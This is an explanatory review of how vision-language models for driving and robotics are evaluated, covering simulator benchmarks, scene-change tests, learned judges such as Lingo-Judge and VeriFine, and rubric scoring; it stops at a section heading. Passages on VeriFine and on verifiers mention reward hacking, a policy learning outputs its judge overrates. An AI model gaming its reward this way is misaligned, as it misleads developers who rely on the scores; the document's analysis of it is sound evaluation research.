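The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who collected published results. For distance, they report a correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers they list give about −0.14. With so few models, neither can be distinguished from zero. The 0.90 for PDMS is much stronger evidence, although with eight models the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

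PDMS also puts some models in the wrong order. SafeDrive has the third-highest PDMS of the eight but only the fifth-highest Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which they say costs SafeDrive points for going too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive that produced these scores leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score. SafeDrive also makes more progress in NAVSIM than two of the models that overtake it on Driving Score. Wang and colleagues found that progress predicts the Driving Score better than NAVSIM's collision rule does (0.83 against 0.45). This doesn't show that collisions matter less, because all eight models score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision rule, which leaves little variation to compare with the Driving Score.

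Cao and colleagues compared many more planners, but most were variants of a few designs, and some simply held their speed or acceleration constant. Planners that range from terrible to good produce a higher correlation than close competitors would. The planners in this comparison also received exact positions instead of images, so the 0.89 correlation doesn't test whether the rebuilt images are good enough. It does show that the second round of planning adds information, with only 13 runs of the model per scene compared with 80 in the full simulation.

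### Changing one thing in the scene

A high closed-loop score can still come from memory if the test repeats situations from training. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes to measure this. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing about it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The models must not train on the new situations. *BLUE* (2026) gives the formula for the relative change in a score *M*:

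$$\text{change}=100\times\frac{M_{\text{changed}}-M_{\text{familiar}}}{M_{\text{familiar}}}$$

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
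| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The rule-based expert's small drop shows that the routes are passable, but it isn't evidence of better generalisation, because the researchers extended the expert to handle the new situations. Orion's small drop is also less impressive than it looks, because Orion already fails half the familiar routes and its score has less room to fall.

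PlanT 2.0 is the most informative case because it receives exact positions, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. At roadworks, its score fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign in the lane. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes for cones and not for a blocked lane. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The four strongest models, including TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner, scored close to 100 on the familiar versions and 0 with the wall.

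Models did better when something familiar looked different but still only required them to slow down, with an average drop of 7.2%. They mostly ignored harmless additions, such as a crowd standing on the pavement. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, SimLingo's violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenes. This was partly a result of the scoring, because SimLingo had usually recognised the sign and stopped, but too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule.

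Reasoning traces can also describe road users that aren't there. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its text often mentioned a nonexistent car or cyclist. Comparing the text with the simulator's list of objects exposes this error without a judge.

### Tasks that a program can check

This exact record also lets a program decide whether a VLM has completed a task. *VERIWORLD* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents 11 kinds of 3D task, such as walking through a maze or hitting a distant target. A program marks each result as passed or failed, and for some tasks a mathematical proof or a simulation guarantees that a solution exists. The researchers gave models the same tasks with images, with relevant facts in text, or with both.

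| Task | Model | Images | Facts in text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a flat layout into a box | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hit a distant target | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Launch a ball on a curved surface | GPT-6.1 Sol | 28% | 28% | 11% |

The first two models could solve the problem when given the facts in writing, but often or always failed to get those facts from the picture. Written facts can also make a task easier in other ways, since a model can calculate its aim from a target's coordinates. On the curved surface, GPT-6.1 Sol did no better with the facts, so it had some difficulty besides reading the image.

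Even an exact check doesn't show why a model failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57% of mazes when it had to send one move at a time, and 93% when it could send several together, with the same total number of moves. The first figure alone would have made a limitation of the controls look like poor spatial reasoning. In the target task, rewording the instructions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 0% to 60% on ten examples.

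*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know where to look. To answer its 3,081 questions, a model may need to move around or handle objects. For example, to judge whether one object is inside another, Gemini 3.1 could look from behind or tip the container. It answered 47.5% of these questions correctly from one view, 40.0% from 30 views along a random route, 67.5% when it chose its own actions, and 97.5% when given the views from a prepared route. People who chose their own actions answered 92.5% correctly. Hong and colleagues conclude that choosing actions is usually a bigger obstacle than interpreting images. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because a prepared route that includes tipping the container nearly reveals the answer.

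The exceptions included questions about geometric arrangements, such as whether three objects form an equilateral triangle. On these, GPT-5 scored 26.0% even with the prepared views, while people scored 86.3%. ESI-Bench also tested Gemini on these arrangements from a single view. Its score rose from 27.5% to 70.8% when it received exact 3D data, but fell to 9.9% when another model estimated the 3D data from images. The simulator checks only the final answer here, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a correct answer found by careful search.

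*Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer et al., 2025) combines 1,149 questions with 58 tasks for simulated cars, drones and robot arms. The simulator checks, for example, whether a car made a turn or a drone reached a pool. Each model gets one attempt per task, but a failed attempt at a complex task can still earn up to 50 points for progress. For example, a drone that starts 100 metres from its target and ends 40 metres away gets 30 points. The best driving score, 31.25 for GPT-5-mini, therefore doesn't mean it completed 31% of the driving tasks.

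GPT-5 scored only 16.75 on the same driving tasks, and the researchers take this as evidence that how well a model connects images to language and action matters more than its size. But each type of machine has only about 19 tasks on average, so the gap amounts to fewer than three completed tasks. The question scores are even weaker evidence, because GPT-5 graded the free-form answers, including its own. The published formula also gives zero to any numerical answer that is off by 1% or more, such as placing a pedestrian at 29.7 metres instead of 30.

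### From the simulator to the street

A simulator score predicts real-world behaviour only if the model responds to simulated images as it would to real ones, simulated people react as real people would, the physics is accurate, and the chosen scenes cover the situations that matter.

In the best direct test of the images, Cao and colleagues gave a planner trained only on real images rebuilt versions of the same views. Its map of roads, walkways and vehicles became less accurate, with the overlap score falling from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.0. They conclude that the rebuilt images preserve the information needed for planning. But the planner also received the car's speed and recent motion, so its driving score may have held up because it relied little on the images. The researchers had also discarded scenes that looked poor after rebuilding. When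 the planner started from the prepared positions, its driving score fell to 44.2. They attribute this to the unfamiliar positions, since the map was almost as accurate as before, but they had no real photographs from those positions for comparison. Waymo's description of its world model includes many convincing examples but no measurements of this kind.

The evidence on how well simulators reproduce other people's behaviour is mostly negative. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that replayed traffic follows real paths but ignores the tested car, while programmed traffic reacts to the car but may do so unrealistically. Either kind can make the car look safer or more dangerous than it is. A replayed pedestrian keeps walking in front of a car that brakes late, when a real person might have jumped back. A programmed driver who always brakes to let the car in makes pushing into traffic look safe. In NAVSIM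 v2, the programmed vehicles also keep strictly to the centre of their lanes.

Models can learn such habits. In one Fail2Drive test, SimLingo and PlanT collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car took the tested car's right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. This was apparently because only emergency vehicles had broken this rule in training, although any driver might break it on a real street.

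How much a simulator's physics matters depends on the machine. NAVSIM v2 moves the car with a simple model of steering and speed that leaves out tyre slip, which is reasonable in gentle driving but not in an emergency stop on a wet road. Lin and colleagues compared indoor robots that teleported between points with robots that had to travel the whole way. One policy's success rate fell from 25.5% with teleporting to 16.7% with travel. Asking the models to reason step by step improved results with teleporting but not with travel. The travel tests also ended an attempt at the first noticeable collision, so part of the drop comes from this stricter rule rather than the physics.

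A learned video model can be useful even though it has no explicit physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team compared video predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot at a table. The simulation ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. It also predicted which changes to the scene would reduce success most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates for the strongest policy. But the predicted success rates were too low throughout, so the system can help developers choose between policies but not estimate how often a policy will fail. The trials were short and the robot moved objects in them, so they don't establish that the method works for a robot crossing a building.

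Coverage is the hardest condition to check, because nobody has a complete list of what matters. World models make rare scenes easier to produce, and Fail2Drive shows that 17 new kinds of scene were enough to expose serious weaknesses in models with good scores. But a collection of striking scenes, such as an elephant on the road, doesn't show how often each would occur. A large amount of simulated driving doesn't guarantee coverage either. Waymo reports billions of miles in virtual worlds, and its cars still drove past stopped school buses.

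A failure in a simulator can be easier to use than a success, because someone can try to reproduce it in the real world. The DeepMind team edited hazards into scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated video, and then reproduced examples with the real robot. Without that last step, a simulated failure is also uncertain evidence of how the robot would behave. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. That is reasonable for models trained in CARLA. But Senna, a driving model trained on real nuScenes recordings, scored 12.5 on Embodied4C's driving tasks in CARLA, and unfamiliar graphics and controls could explain much of the low score.

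## Judges that read the reasoning and look at the scene

A simulator's list of objects can show that a trace mentions a nonexistent cyclist, but it is much less useful for checking the rest of the explanation. "Slowing for the pedestrian stepping off the right-hand kerb" and "Braking, crosswalk occupied" are both good explanations of the same stop, though they share almost no words. Changing "off" to "onto" in the first explanation gives the wrong reason for the stop, because a pedestrian stepping onto the kerb has finished crossing. Nobody could list every acceptable explanation in advance, so checking free-form reasoning takes a person or a judge, and people are too slow for a training run that needs more than a million grades.

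### Comparing an answer with a human one

Driving researchers first made the task easier by comparing the model's text with a reference text. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) splits the reasoning about a scene into linked questions. The model names the important objects, predicts what they will do and lists safe actions, and its earlier answers become context for later questions. Its final decision is one of five speeds and one of five steering directions, which a program can mark. *DriveLM* gives the free-form answers two scores, neither of which uses the picture. One measures how closely the structure of the answer resembles that of a reference answer. The other is a number that ChatGPT-3.5 returns after receiving the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

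*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed, with examples from the British self-driving company Wayve, that scoring answers by matching words can go badly wrong. CIDEr, a common measure, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. One model answered that the traffic lights were red when the reference answer said green, and it scored 329, one of the highest scores among the examples. Another model answered that no cars were driving in its direction, which meant the same as the reference answer, "None", but it scored 0.11.

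The alternative they built, Lingo-Judge, is a small text classifier trained on answers that people had marked as right or wrong. It estimates the probability *F* that an answer is correct, given the question and a human answer. Each test question has two human answers, and the better match counts:

$$S=\max_{j\in\{1,2\}}F(\text{question},\ \text{human answer}_j,\ \text{model's answer})$$

Lingo-Judge scored the red-light answer 0.05 and the answer about the cars 0.96. It graded the whole test in about 10 seconds, while GPT-4 took 13 to 50 minutes.

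Lingo-Judge grades an answer by comparing it with a human's, so its grades depend on what the human wrote. In one example, the human answer described turning left and then keeping a safe distance from some cyclists. A model answered that it was slowing to keep a safe distance from the cyclist ahead. Lingo-Judge rejected this answer, although the annotators accepted it. In another example, the question was whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, and the human had written that there was no crossing. Lingo-Judge accepted the model's answer that no vehicles had stopped at the crossing.

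A reference-free judge receives the scene, usually as camera images with the car's speed and instruction, instead of a human answer. It can accept a good explanation that nobody wrote in advance, and developers don't have to pay for thousands of human answers. But without a human answer describing the scene, the judge has to find objects such as pedestrians itself, and VLMs often got positions and distances wrong in the spatial tests.

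### What correlation and mean error hide

To test a judge, researchers have people score the same outputs and compare the two sets of scores. For *N* outputs, with $s_i$ as the judge's score, $h_i$ as the human score and bars for averages, the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the disagreement:

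$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|s_i-h_i|$$

Suppose people score four outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A judge that scores every output 0.2 too high has an MAE of 0.2 and a correlation of 1, so correlation alone doesn't reveal that it is consistently too generous. A judge that gives every output 0.5 has the same MAE even though it cannot tell a good output from a bad one, so MAE alone isn't enough to show whether a judge is useful.

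Correlation can also hide a more serious problem when the outputs come from different scenes:

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scene, output A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy scene, output B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard scene, output A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard scene, output B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In this example, the correlation is 0.95 and the MAE is only 0.1, yet the judge scores the worse output higher in both scenes. The correlation is high because the judge has learned which scenes are easy. The reinforcement learning described earlier compares outputs for the same scene, so this judge would push a policy toward the worse output every time.

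Averaging scores over each model hides even more of a judge's mistakes, because errors on individual answers largely cancel out. Lingo-Judge's best-known result is a correlation of 0.993 with human scores, but Marcu and colleagues calculated it from 17 averages, one for each of 15 models and two groups of people. When Zhou and colleagues tested Lingo-Judge on individual driving explanations, which were a different kind of text from the short answers it was trained on, the correlation was 0.65. Even the averages can be far off when a model writes in an unfamiliar style. The model FUYU gave long and mostly wrong answers, and Lingo-Judge rated 45.4% of them as correct, while people accepted 17.7%.

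### The VeriFine rubrics

VeriFine, which Zhou and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities introduced in October 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far at a reference-free judge of driving and navigation reasoning. The system alternates between using a judge to improve a policy and using the policy's new mistakes to improve the judge. For driving, the judge gives 1 for yes or 0 for no on five questions:

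- Does the proposed action match the driving instruction? (*m*)
- Is the action safe in this scene? (*s*)
- Do the claims match what is visible? (*g*)
- Does the reasoning include everything that should affect the car's behaviour? (*c*)
- Does it correctly explain how those things lead to the action? (*k*)

These questions cover spatial grounding, causal relevance and safety, but not faithfulness, because none of them asks whether the text determined the path. The judge combines the answers into an action score *A*, a component score *C* and a total:

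$$A=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } m=0\\ \tfrac12(m+s) & \text{if } m=1\end{cases}\qquad C=\tfrac13(g+c+k)\qquad \text{score}=0.6A+0.4C$$

The navigation rubric drops the question about completeness and replaces the match with the instruction by progress towards the goal (*p*). Progress includes exploring sensibly while the goal is out of sight and stopping on arrival. Safety multiplies everything:

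$$\text{score}=s\left(0.6\,p+0.4\times\frac{g+k}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a car is instructed to go straight, and a pedestrian is stepping onto the crosswalk ahead. One output correctly describes the pedestrian and proposes speeding up to get past first. This follows the instruction but is unsafe, so *A* is 0.5 and the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Another output describes the scene equally well but proposes turning into an empty side street. This is safe but departs from the instruction, so *A* is 0 and the total is 0.4. The table shows other combinations, with the score a robot would get for the equivalent decision.

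| Proposed action | Explanation | Driving score | Navigation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction, safe | All correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follows the instruction, unsafe | All correct | 0.7 | 0 |
| Follows the instruction, safe | All wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Departs from the instruction, safe | All correct | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Departs from the instruction, unsafe | All correct | 0.4 | 0 |

The driving rubric scores a dangerous action with a perfect explanation higher than a safe action that follows the instruction but has a bad explanation. If the car doesn't follow its instruction, safety doesn't affect the score.

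Zhou and colleagues explain why they treat the two tasks differently. A driving decision often depends on a few critical things, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road. They want to give credit for noticing these even when the chosen action is unsafe, so that the score distinguishes misunderstanding the scene from choosing badly. For a robot still looking for its goal, a productive direction matters more than a complete description, and they treat safety as a precondition.

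This is a good reason to record the five answers separately, which the judge already does. It is a weaker reason to combine them into a total, because the total is the reward in driving. Suppose a policy produces four outputs for the crosswalk, two that speed past the pedestrian and two that turn safely into the side street. The average score is 0.55, so the dangerous outputs have an advantage of +0.15 and the safe ones −0.15. Training on this scene would make the policy more likely to speed past. If another output stopped for the pedestrian and scored 1, training would favour that one most, but it can't reward stopping if the policy never tries it.

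Some partial credit is useful in training because if every unsafe output scored 0, a group of entirely unsafe outputs would have equal scores and the policy would learn nothing from them. But the rubric could give credit for understanding the scene without putting the instruction ahead of safety. If *A* were 0 for an unsafe action instead of for a departure from the instruction, the dangerous output would score 0.4 and the safe turn 0.7, with both still getting full credit for their descriptions. In navigation, where the rubric is stricter, the score only helps to choose training examples.

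### A large teacher and a small student

The first version of the judge is a large general model, Claude Opus 5, with the rubric in its instructions. It receives three recent camera frames, the car's motion, the driving instruction and the policy's output, and returns the five answers with an explanation. Each judgement takes about 21 seconds. One training run uses 2,700 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 1.4 million judgements, which would take 335 days if run one after another.

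Zhou and colleagues therefore used this "teacher" to label 35,000 examples and trained a small "student" judge on them. The student is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL already trained to plan paths on NVIDIA's driving data. It outputs the five answers in 0.07 seconds, without writing any text. At that speed, the same run needs about 27 hours of judging. Student versions that wrote out their reasoning first took 2.4 seconds and agreed less well with people (*r* = 0.76, compared with 0.82).

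The rubric's five questions stayed the same, but the detailed instructions for answering them changed through coactive calibration. Experts first score a set of outputs. An AI agent then proposes revisions to the instructions and keeps those that bring the teacher's scores closer to the experts' without making the teacher much worse on older cases. When progress stalls, the experts review the remaining disagreements alongside the teacher's answers and explanations. They can correct the teacher, clarify the rubric or change their own scores. For example, an expert who marked a trace as wrong for mentioning a cyclist should change that score if the teacher's explanation identifies a cyclist partly hidden behind a van.

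Calibration raised Opus 5's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.85. Most of that gain must come from the instructions, since the model didn't change. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out near the end of the work, were not clearly better with the final rubric, but the researchers had tuned that rubric using Opus 5.

Letting people revise their labels also creates a risk that a fluent explanation can persuade an expert who was right, which would raise agreement by moving the expert towards the judge. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by having a separate group of trained annotators score the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and then freezing those labels. The correlations therefore don't simply reflect experts who changed their minds, but they still measure agreement with people whom the same organisation trained.

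### From 0.72 to 0.07

The first round of calibration used mostly ordinary driving scenes. On 514 such test cases, the student's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores. The student was a usable judge by the usual standards, and the researchers trained a policy with it.

They then collected outputs from the improved policy, focusing on difficult situations such as pedestrians and obstacles entering the car's lane. On 218 of these cases, the same judge's correlation with people was 0.07. The usual 95% interval for that many cases is about −0.06 to 0.20, so its scores were almost no help in identifying good outputs. After a second calibration on 179 similar cases, the new student's correlation reached 0.74. The third round worked on the remaining errors and added no new kind of case. Over all 732 test cases, the student's correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and its MAE ended at 0.17.

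The result shows that testing a judge once, on typical scenes, is not enough to justify relying on it throughout training. The 0.72 from the first test gave no sign of trouble.

However, the 0.07 probably exaggerates how badly the first judge would do on hard scenes in general. Zhou and colleagues chose the second set partly to include cases where the judge disagreed with people and outputs near the limit of what it could assess. A judge will score badly on cases selected for its mistakes, and almost any other judge will score better. Selection can't explain all of the recovery, since 0.74 is a good score by itself, but the size of the jump doesn't fairly measure how much calibration helped.

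The scenes were also harder, and the outputs came from a new policy that had been rewarded for scoring well with this judge. Such a policy may learn to produce outputs the judge overrates, a form of reward hacking discussed in the next section. Scoring the original policy's outputs on the same hard scenes would show how much of the drop came from the scenes alone.

### The rise from 60.56 to 71.61

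The policy was a version of Alpamayo 1.5 that the researchers describe as having 8 billion parameters. In every round, they restarted from the same weights and trained on 25,000 scenes from a pool of 400,000. The judge provided the reward and helped to choose the scenes, favouring those that exposed the policy's current weaknesses. For comparison, they trained other policies on randomly chosen scenes. A fixed reference-based judge then scored all the policies from 0 to 100 on 2,772 test scenes.

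| Judge used as the reward | Score, random scenes | Score, selected scenes | ADE, selected scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.56 | 60.56 | 2.139 m |
| Round 1 | 58.71 | 67.30 | 2.177 m |
| Round 2 | 65.32 | 70.59 | 2.139 m |
| Round 3 | 68.53 | 71.61 | 2.117 m |

The main result is the increase from 60.56 to 71.61, but the column for random scenes is more informative about the judge, because only the reward changed between rounds. Training with the first judge, which agreed with people at 0.72 on ordinary scenes, made the policy slightly worse than before training and raised its ADE to 2.594 metres. Training with the third judge gave a score almost 10 points higher than training with the first. Choosing the scenes added 8.6 points in the first round but only 3.1 in the third, so careful selection seems to have partly made up for a poor reward.

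The best policy trained with a reference-based judge scored 67.70. The policy trained with the first reference-free judge almost matched this, and those trained with later ones beat it, without needing a human explanation for each training scene. This may be the most useful finding for developers with millions of unlabelled recordings.

It is harder to establish how much the policy improved. The fixed evaluator has no access to the scene. It is a version of Lingo-Judge that the researchers trained further on about 500,000 pairs of explanations, which Claude, GPT and Gemini models had graded using the rubric. Claude was also the teacher for the reward judge. Because the evaluator stayed fixed and used human-checked references, it is a better measure than the changing reward judge, but the two apply many of the same criteria for a good explanation. If the rubric undervalues safety, the evaluator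 may too.

The policy's score from the final reward judge rose from 68.05 to 83.13, a gain of 15 points instead of 11. Zhou and colleagues explain that a reference-free judge can credit safe alternatives to the recorded behaviour. A policy trained to raise a judge's score also tends to improve most on that score, and the two explanations are hard to separate here.

The car's path hardly changed. ADE fell by only 2 centimetres, which is unsurprising because the reward applied to the reasoning, not the path. Driving may still have improved, since ADE is a poor measure of safety, but neither reasoning score shows that it did. In NVIDIA's earlier experiment, rewarding only the reasoning made the text and path agree less often, and the same could have happened here.

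NVIDIA built the starting policy, the judge and the evaluator, and the experiments rely on 2 million internal driving clips. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the work or check whether the judge accepts the kinds of mistake that its developers also tend to overlook. The results come from one closed system whose parts were developed to agree with each other, though they show no sign of manipulation by NVIDIA.

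A smaller test is more independent because people scored the outputs directly. A separate policy produced six candidate outputs for each of 401 new scenes, and each judge picked one per scene. The final judge's picks averaged 78.6 out of 100 on the human scores, higher than the picks of Lingo-Judge or the second-round judge and about equal to those of the fixed evaluator, which had access to the human references. The test also measures whether the judge can rank outputs for the same scene, which the overall correlation does not. A blind comparison in which people score outputs from the starting and final policies is still missing.

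### Judges for robots

Zhou and colleagues repeated the process for indoor navigation with a 2-billion-parameter policy and scenes from the VLNVerse simulator. The policy learned by copying examples the judge helped select. Its reasoning score rose from 68.09 to 77.59, and the correlation between the judge's scores and people's approached 0.85. Each of the 220 test samples covers a single decision, such as whether to enter a doorway. The score therefore doesn't show whether the robot would have reached its destination, because a series of individually sensible turns can still lead it in circles.

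In *PhyCritic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer a question about a video itself and then use its answer when comparing two other responses. Most of the training reward was for picking the better response, and a smaller part was for answering the question correctly. On a test of 225 pairs, mostly about robots, the trained judge picked the better response 68.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original model, which is close to chance, and 78.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

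Without the step of answering first, the trained judge scored 64.4%, a difference of only eight pairs. The driving part of the test, taken from LingoQA, is too small to support strong conclusions. Its scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 pairs, and PhyCritic got 60% of them right. The "right" response in each pair was also the one with the correct final answer, so a judge could do well without assessing the reasoning.

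Xiong and colleagues found that the judge's verdict was strongly linked to its own answer, and that it judged better when it had answered correctly. They take this as support for having the judge solve the problem before judging. The link also means that what the judge overlooks affects its verdict, so if it misses a pedestrian, it will probably prefer the response that misses the pedestrian too. The method needs training questions with known answers, and such answers are hard to supply for open-ended questions such as why a car should slow down.

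For many robot tasks, developers can judge the result without checking the reasoning. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained judges to watch a video of a robot and rate its progress on an instruction from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers made failure examples by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil or by cutting it off before the robot had finished. On 2,831 human-checked examples, their 8-billion-parameter judge had a mean absolute error of 0.665 levels, the lowest of 22 models, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots.

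An average error below one level is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always answered 3 would have an MAE of only 1.2 if the five levels were equally common. The error also varied widely between robots. On recordings of one two-armed robot, the best judge was off by 1.394 levels on average.

Lee and colleagues then used the judges as rewards to train a real robot arm and counted its successes in 20 trials per task. Success does not depend on any judge's output, so these trials provide an outside check that the VeriFine results lack.

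| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

A quarter-level difference in MAE came with a 40-percentage-point difference on the monkey task. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the order was the same on both tasks, and in simulation a judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy it trained. Judging the outcome works well for a drawer, because the video shows whether it is open. It would not work for the car that drove past the parked van at 47 km/h, because the decision was bad even though the outcome was fine.

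### Choosing among candidates

A judge can also improve a robot's behaviour without further training of the policy, by choosing among proposed actions. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, built a system called CoVer-VLA for robot arms. Before the robot starts, a VLM rewords the user's instruction in several ways, because robot policies are sensitive to wording. In the experiments, the policy then proposed five actions for each of eight wordings, making 40 candidates. A 1-billion-parameter verifier scored how well each action fitted the scene and the original instruction. The system picked the wording with the highest average score, then the highest-scoring action for that wording, with no written reasoning involved in the process.

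The researchers tested the system with deliberately difficult instructions. On familiar tasks in simulation, the original policy succeeded 41.5% of the time. Training it on reworded instructions raised this to 44%, while adding the verifier to the unchanged policy raised it by about 16 percentage points. Using one random rewording without the verifier gave 42.3%, so the improvement came from the verifier's choices rather than the rewording itself. On two tasks with a real robot arm, the verifier raised success by 30 and 60 percentage points over the policy trained on reworded instructions. The gains would be smaller with clearer instructions.

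The verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds, but the policy has to generate every candidate action. In tests with a newer policy on a desktop graphics card, one action took 63 milliseconds in total and 16 took 453. Kwok and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot arm. A car with a tenth of a second for each plan could consider only two candidates at that speed, and the verifier cannot choose a safe path if neither is safe.

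## Why reliable verifiers of physical reasoning are hard to build

VeriFine's first judge agreed well with people on ordinary scenes and hardly at all on a later set of hard ones. Larger judges and more human labels should reduce such failures, but there are four reasons to expect the problem to last:

- A verifier has to perceive the scene well enough to check what the model says about it.
- Several different actions may be acceptable in the same scene.
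- A good outcome does not show that the reasoning was good.
- Training against a score strengthens whatever the score wrongly rewards.

Each of these claims has a reasonable objection, and the objections help to identify where developers can rely on a verifier.

### Perceiving the scene

A verifier that isn't given exact positions has to locate a pedestrian on its own before it can check a claim about them. Even models built for robots make mistakes at this stage. In examples from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

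Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, tested how reliable the judges are in VALOR, their system for answering spatial questions about photographs. In VALOR, one language model writes a plan and a short program, which calls vision tools to detect objects and estimate depth. A second language model judges the plan and program by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan covers every spatial relation in the original question. The researchers labelled 100 outputs by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their labels 87% of the time, Qwen3-8B 15% and Llama-3.2-11B 7%.

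An output may count as a match only when all four yes-or-no answers agree, which would explain why the two low figures are below 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a single question. Guessing would match all four answers about 6% of the time. These judges also never received the photograph, so the audit shows that small models can fail at the logical part of judging even when they don't have to interpret an image.

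Another of VALOR's verifiers does use the image. An object detector proposes too many boxes, and a VLM removes the bad ones in three steps. Marsili and Gkioxari scored this on 100 samples by dividing the correct boxes by the total of correct, wrong and missed ones. The score was 0.45 after a first pass over the whole image, 0.50 after the VLM checked each box close up, and 0.75 after it removed duplicates. The close-up check therefore added little, and a quarter of the boxes in the final total were still wrong or missing.

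The usual objection is that checking is easier than answering. For example, it is easier to check a marked route through a maze than to find one. *Alpamayo-R1* uses this argument to justify grading driving explanations with large AI models that are not good drivers themselves. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a simulator. Its model, CriticVLA, plans a rough path, lists the risks in it and then draws a better one. It succeeded on 73.3% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier models in the paper's comparison. Privileged information makes checking easier still, because a program given exact positions can detect a collision without having to perceive the scene.

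In these examples, however, the judges had help with much of the perceiving. The judge in *Alpamayo-R1* receives a reference explanation and grades how well the model's text agrees with it. CriticVLA learned from 12.9 million paths whose faults a program had labelled using exact data from the simulator, and this extra training may also explain part of its lead. A judge looking at a new street has neither kind of help. Some claims are also no easier to check than to make. A judge can confirm that a pedestrian is on the crosswalk by looking in one place, but to confirm that nothing requires the car to brake, it has to search the whole scene, as the driver did. Adapting a driving model to act as the judge may not help, because training models to drive seems to lower their accuracy on causal questions.

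### More than one acceptable action

A car can safely stop 5 or 10 metres before a crosswalk, so a verifier that compares every path with one recording will give low scores to some good driving. One alternative is to have people rate several paths, as Waymo did for its Rater Feedback Score.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two problems with using that score for training. It compares positions only at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve towards a cyclist at four seconds and lose nothing. It also takes the best result from up to three rated paths, so a model can learn to imitate whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. The paper's training reward instead compares positions at every second from one to five, and combines the ratings with fixed weights. A path with rating $y_p$ gets the weight

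$$w_p=\frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the higher ratings dominate.

This closes both gaps but partly restores the original problem. Suppose raters gave 9 to braking behind an obstacle and 8 to driving around it, and the two paths are so far apart that matching one earns nothing from the other. Under the original score, the choices earn 9 and 8. With $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so braking earns 5.6 and driving around earns 3.0. The raters considered driving around nearly as good as braking, but the model now gets about half as much for it.

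Rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety accept any path that keeps the required distances, so they don't need a list of acceptable paths. But they need exact positions and leave out much of what makes driving sensible in context.

Labels can differ on the reason for an action as well as on the action itself. When our car waits behind another one at a red light, the light is the cause under CausalDriveBench's removal test. Under the labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators should choose the stopped car over the light, unless our car is first in the queue. Both rules are defensible, but a verifier based on one would give a lower score to a model trained on the other.

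### What a right outcome leaves open

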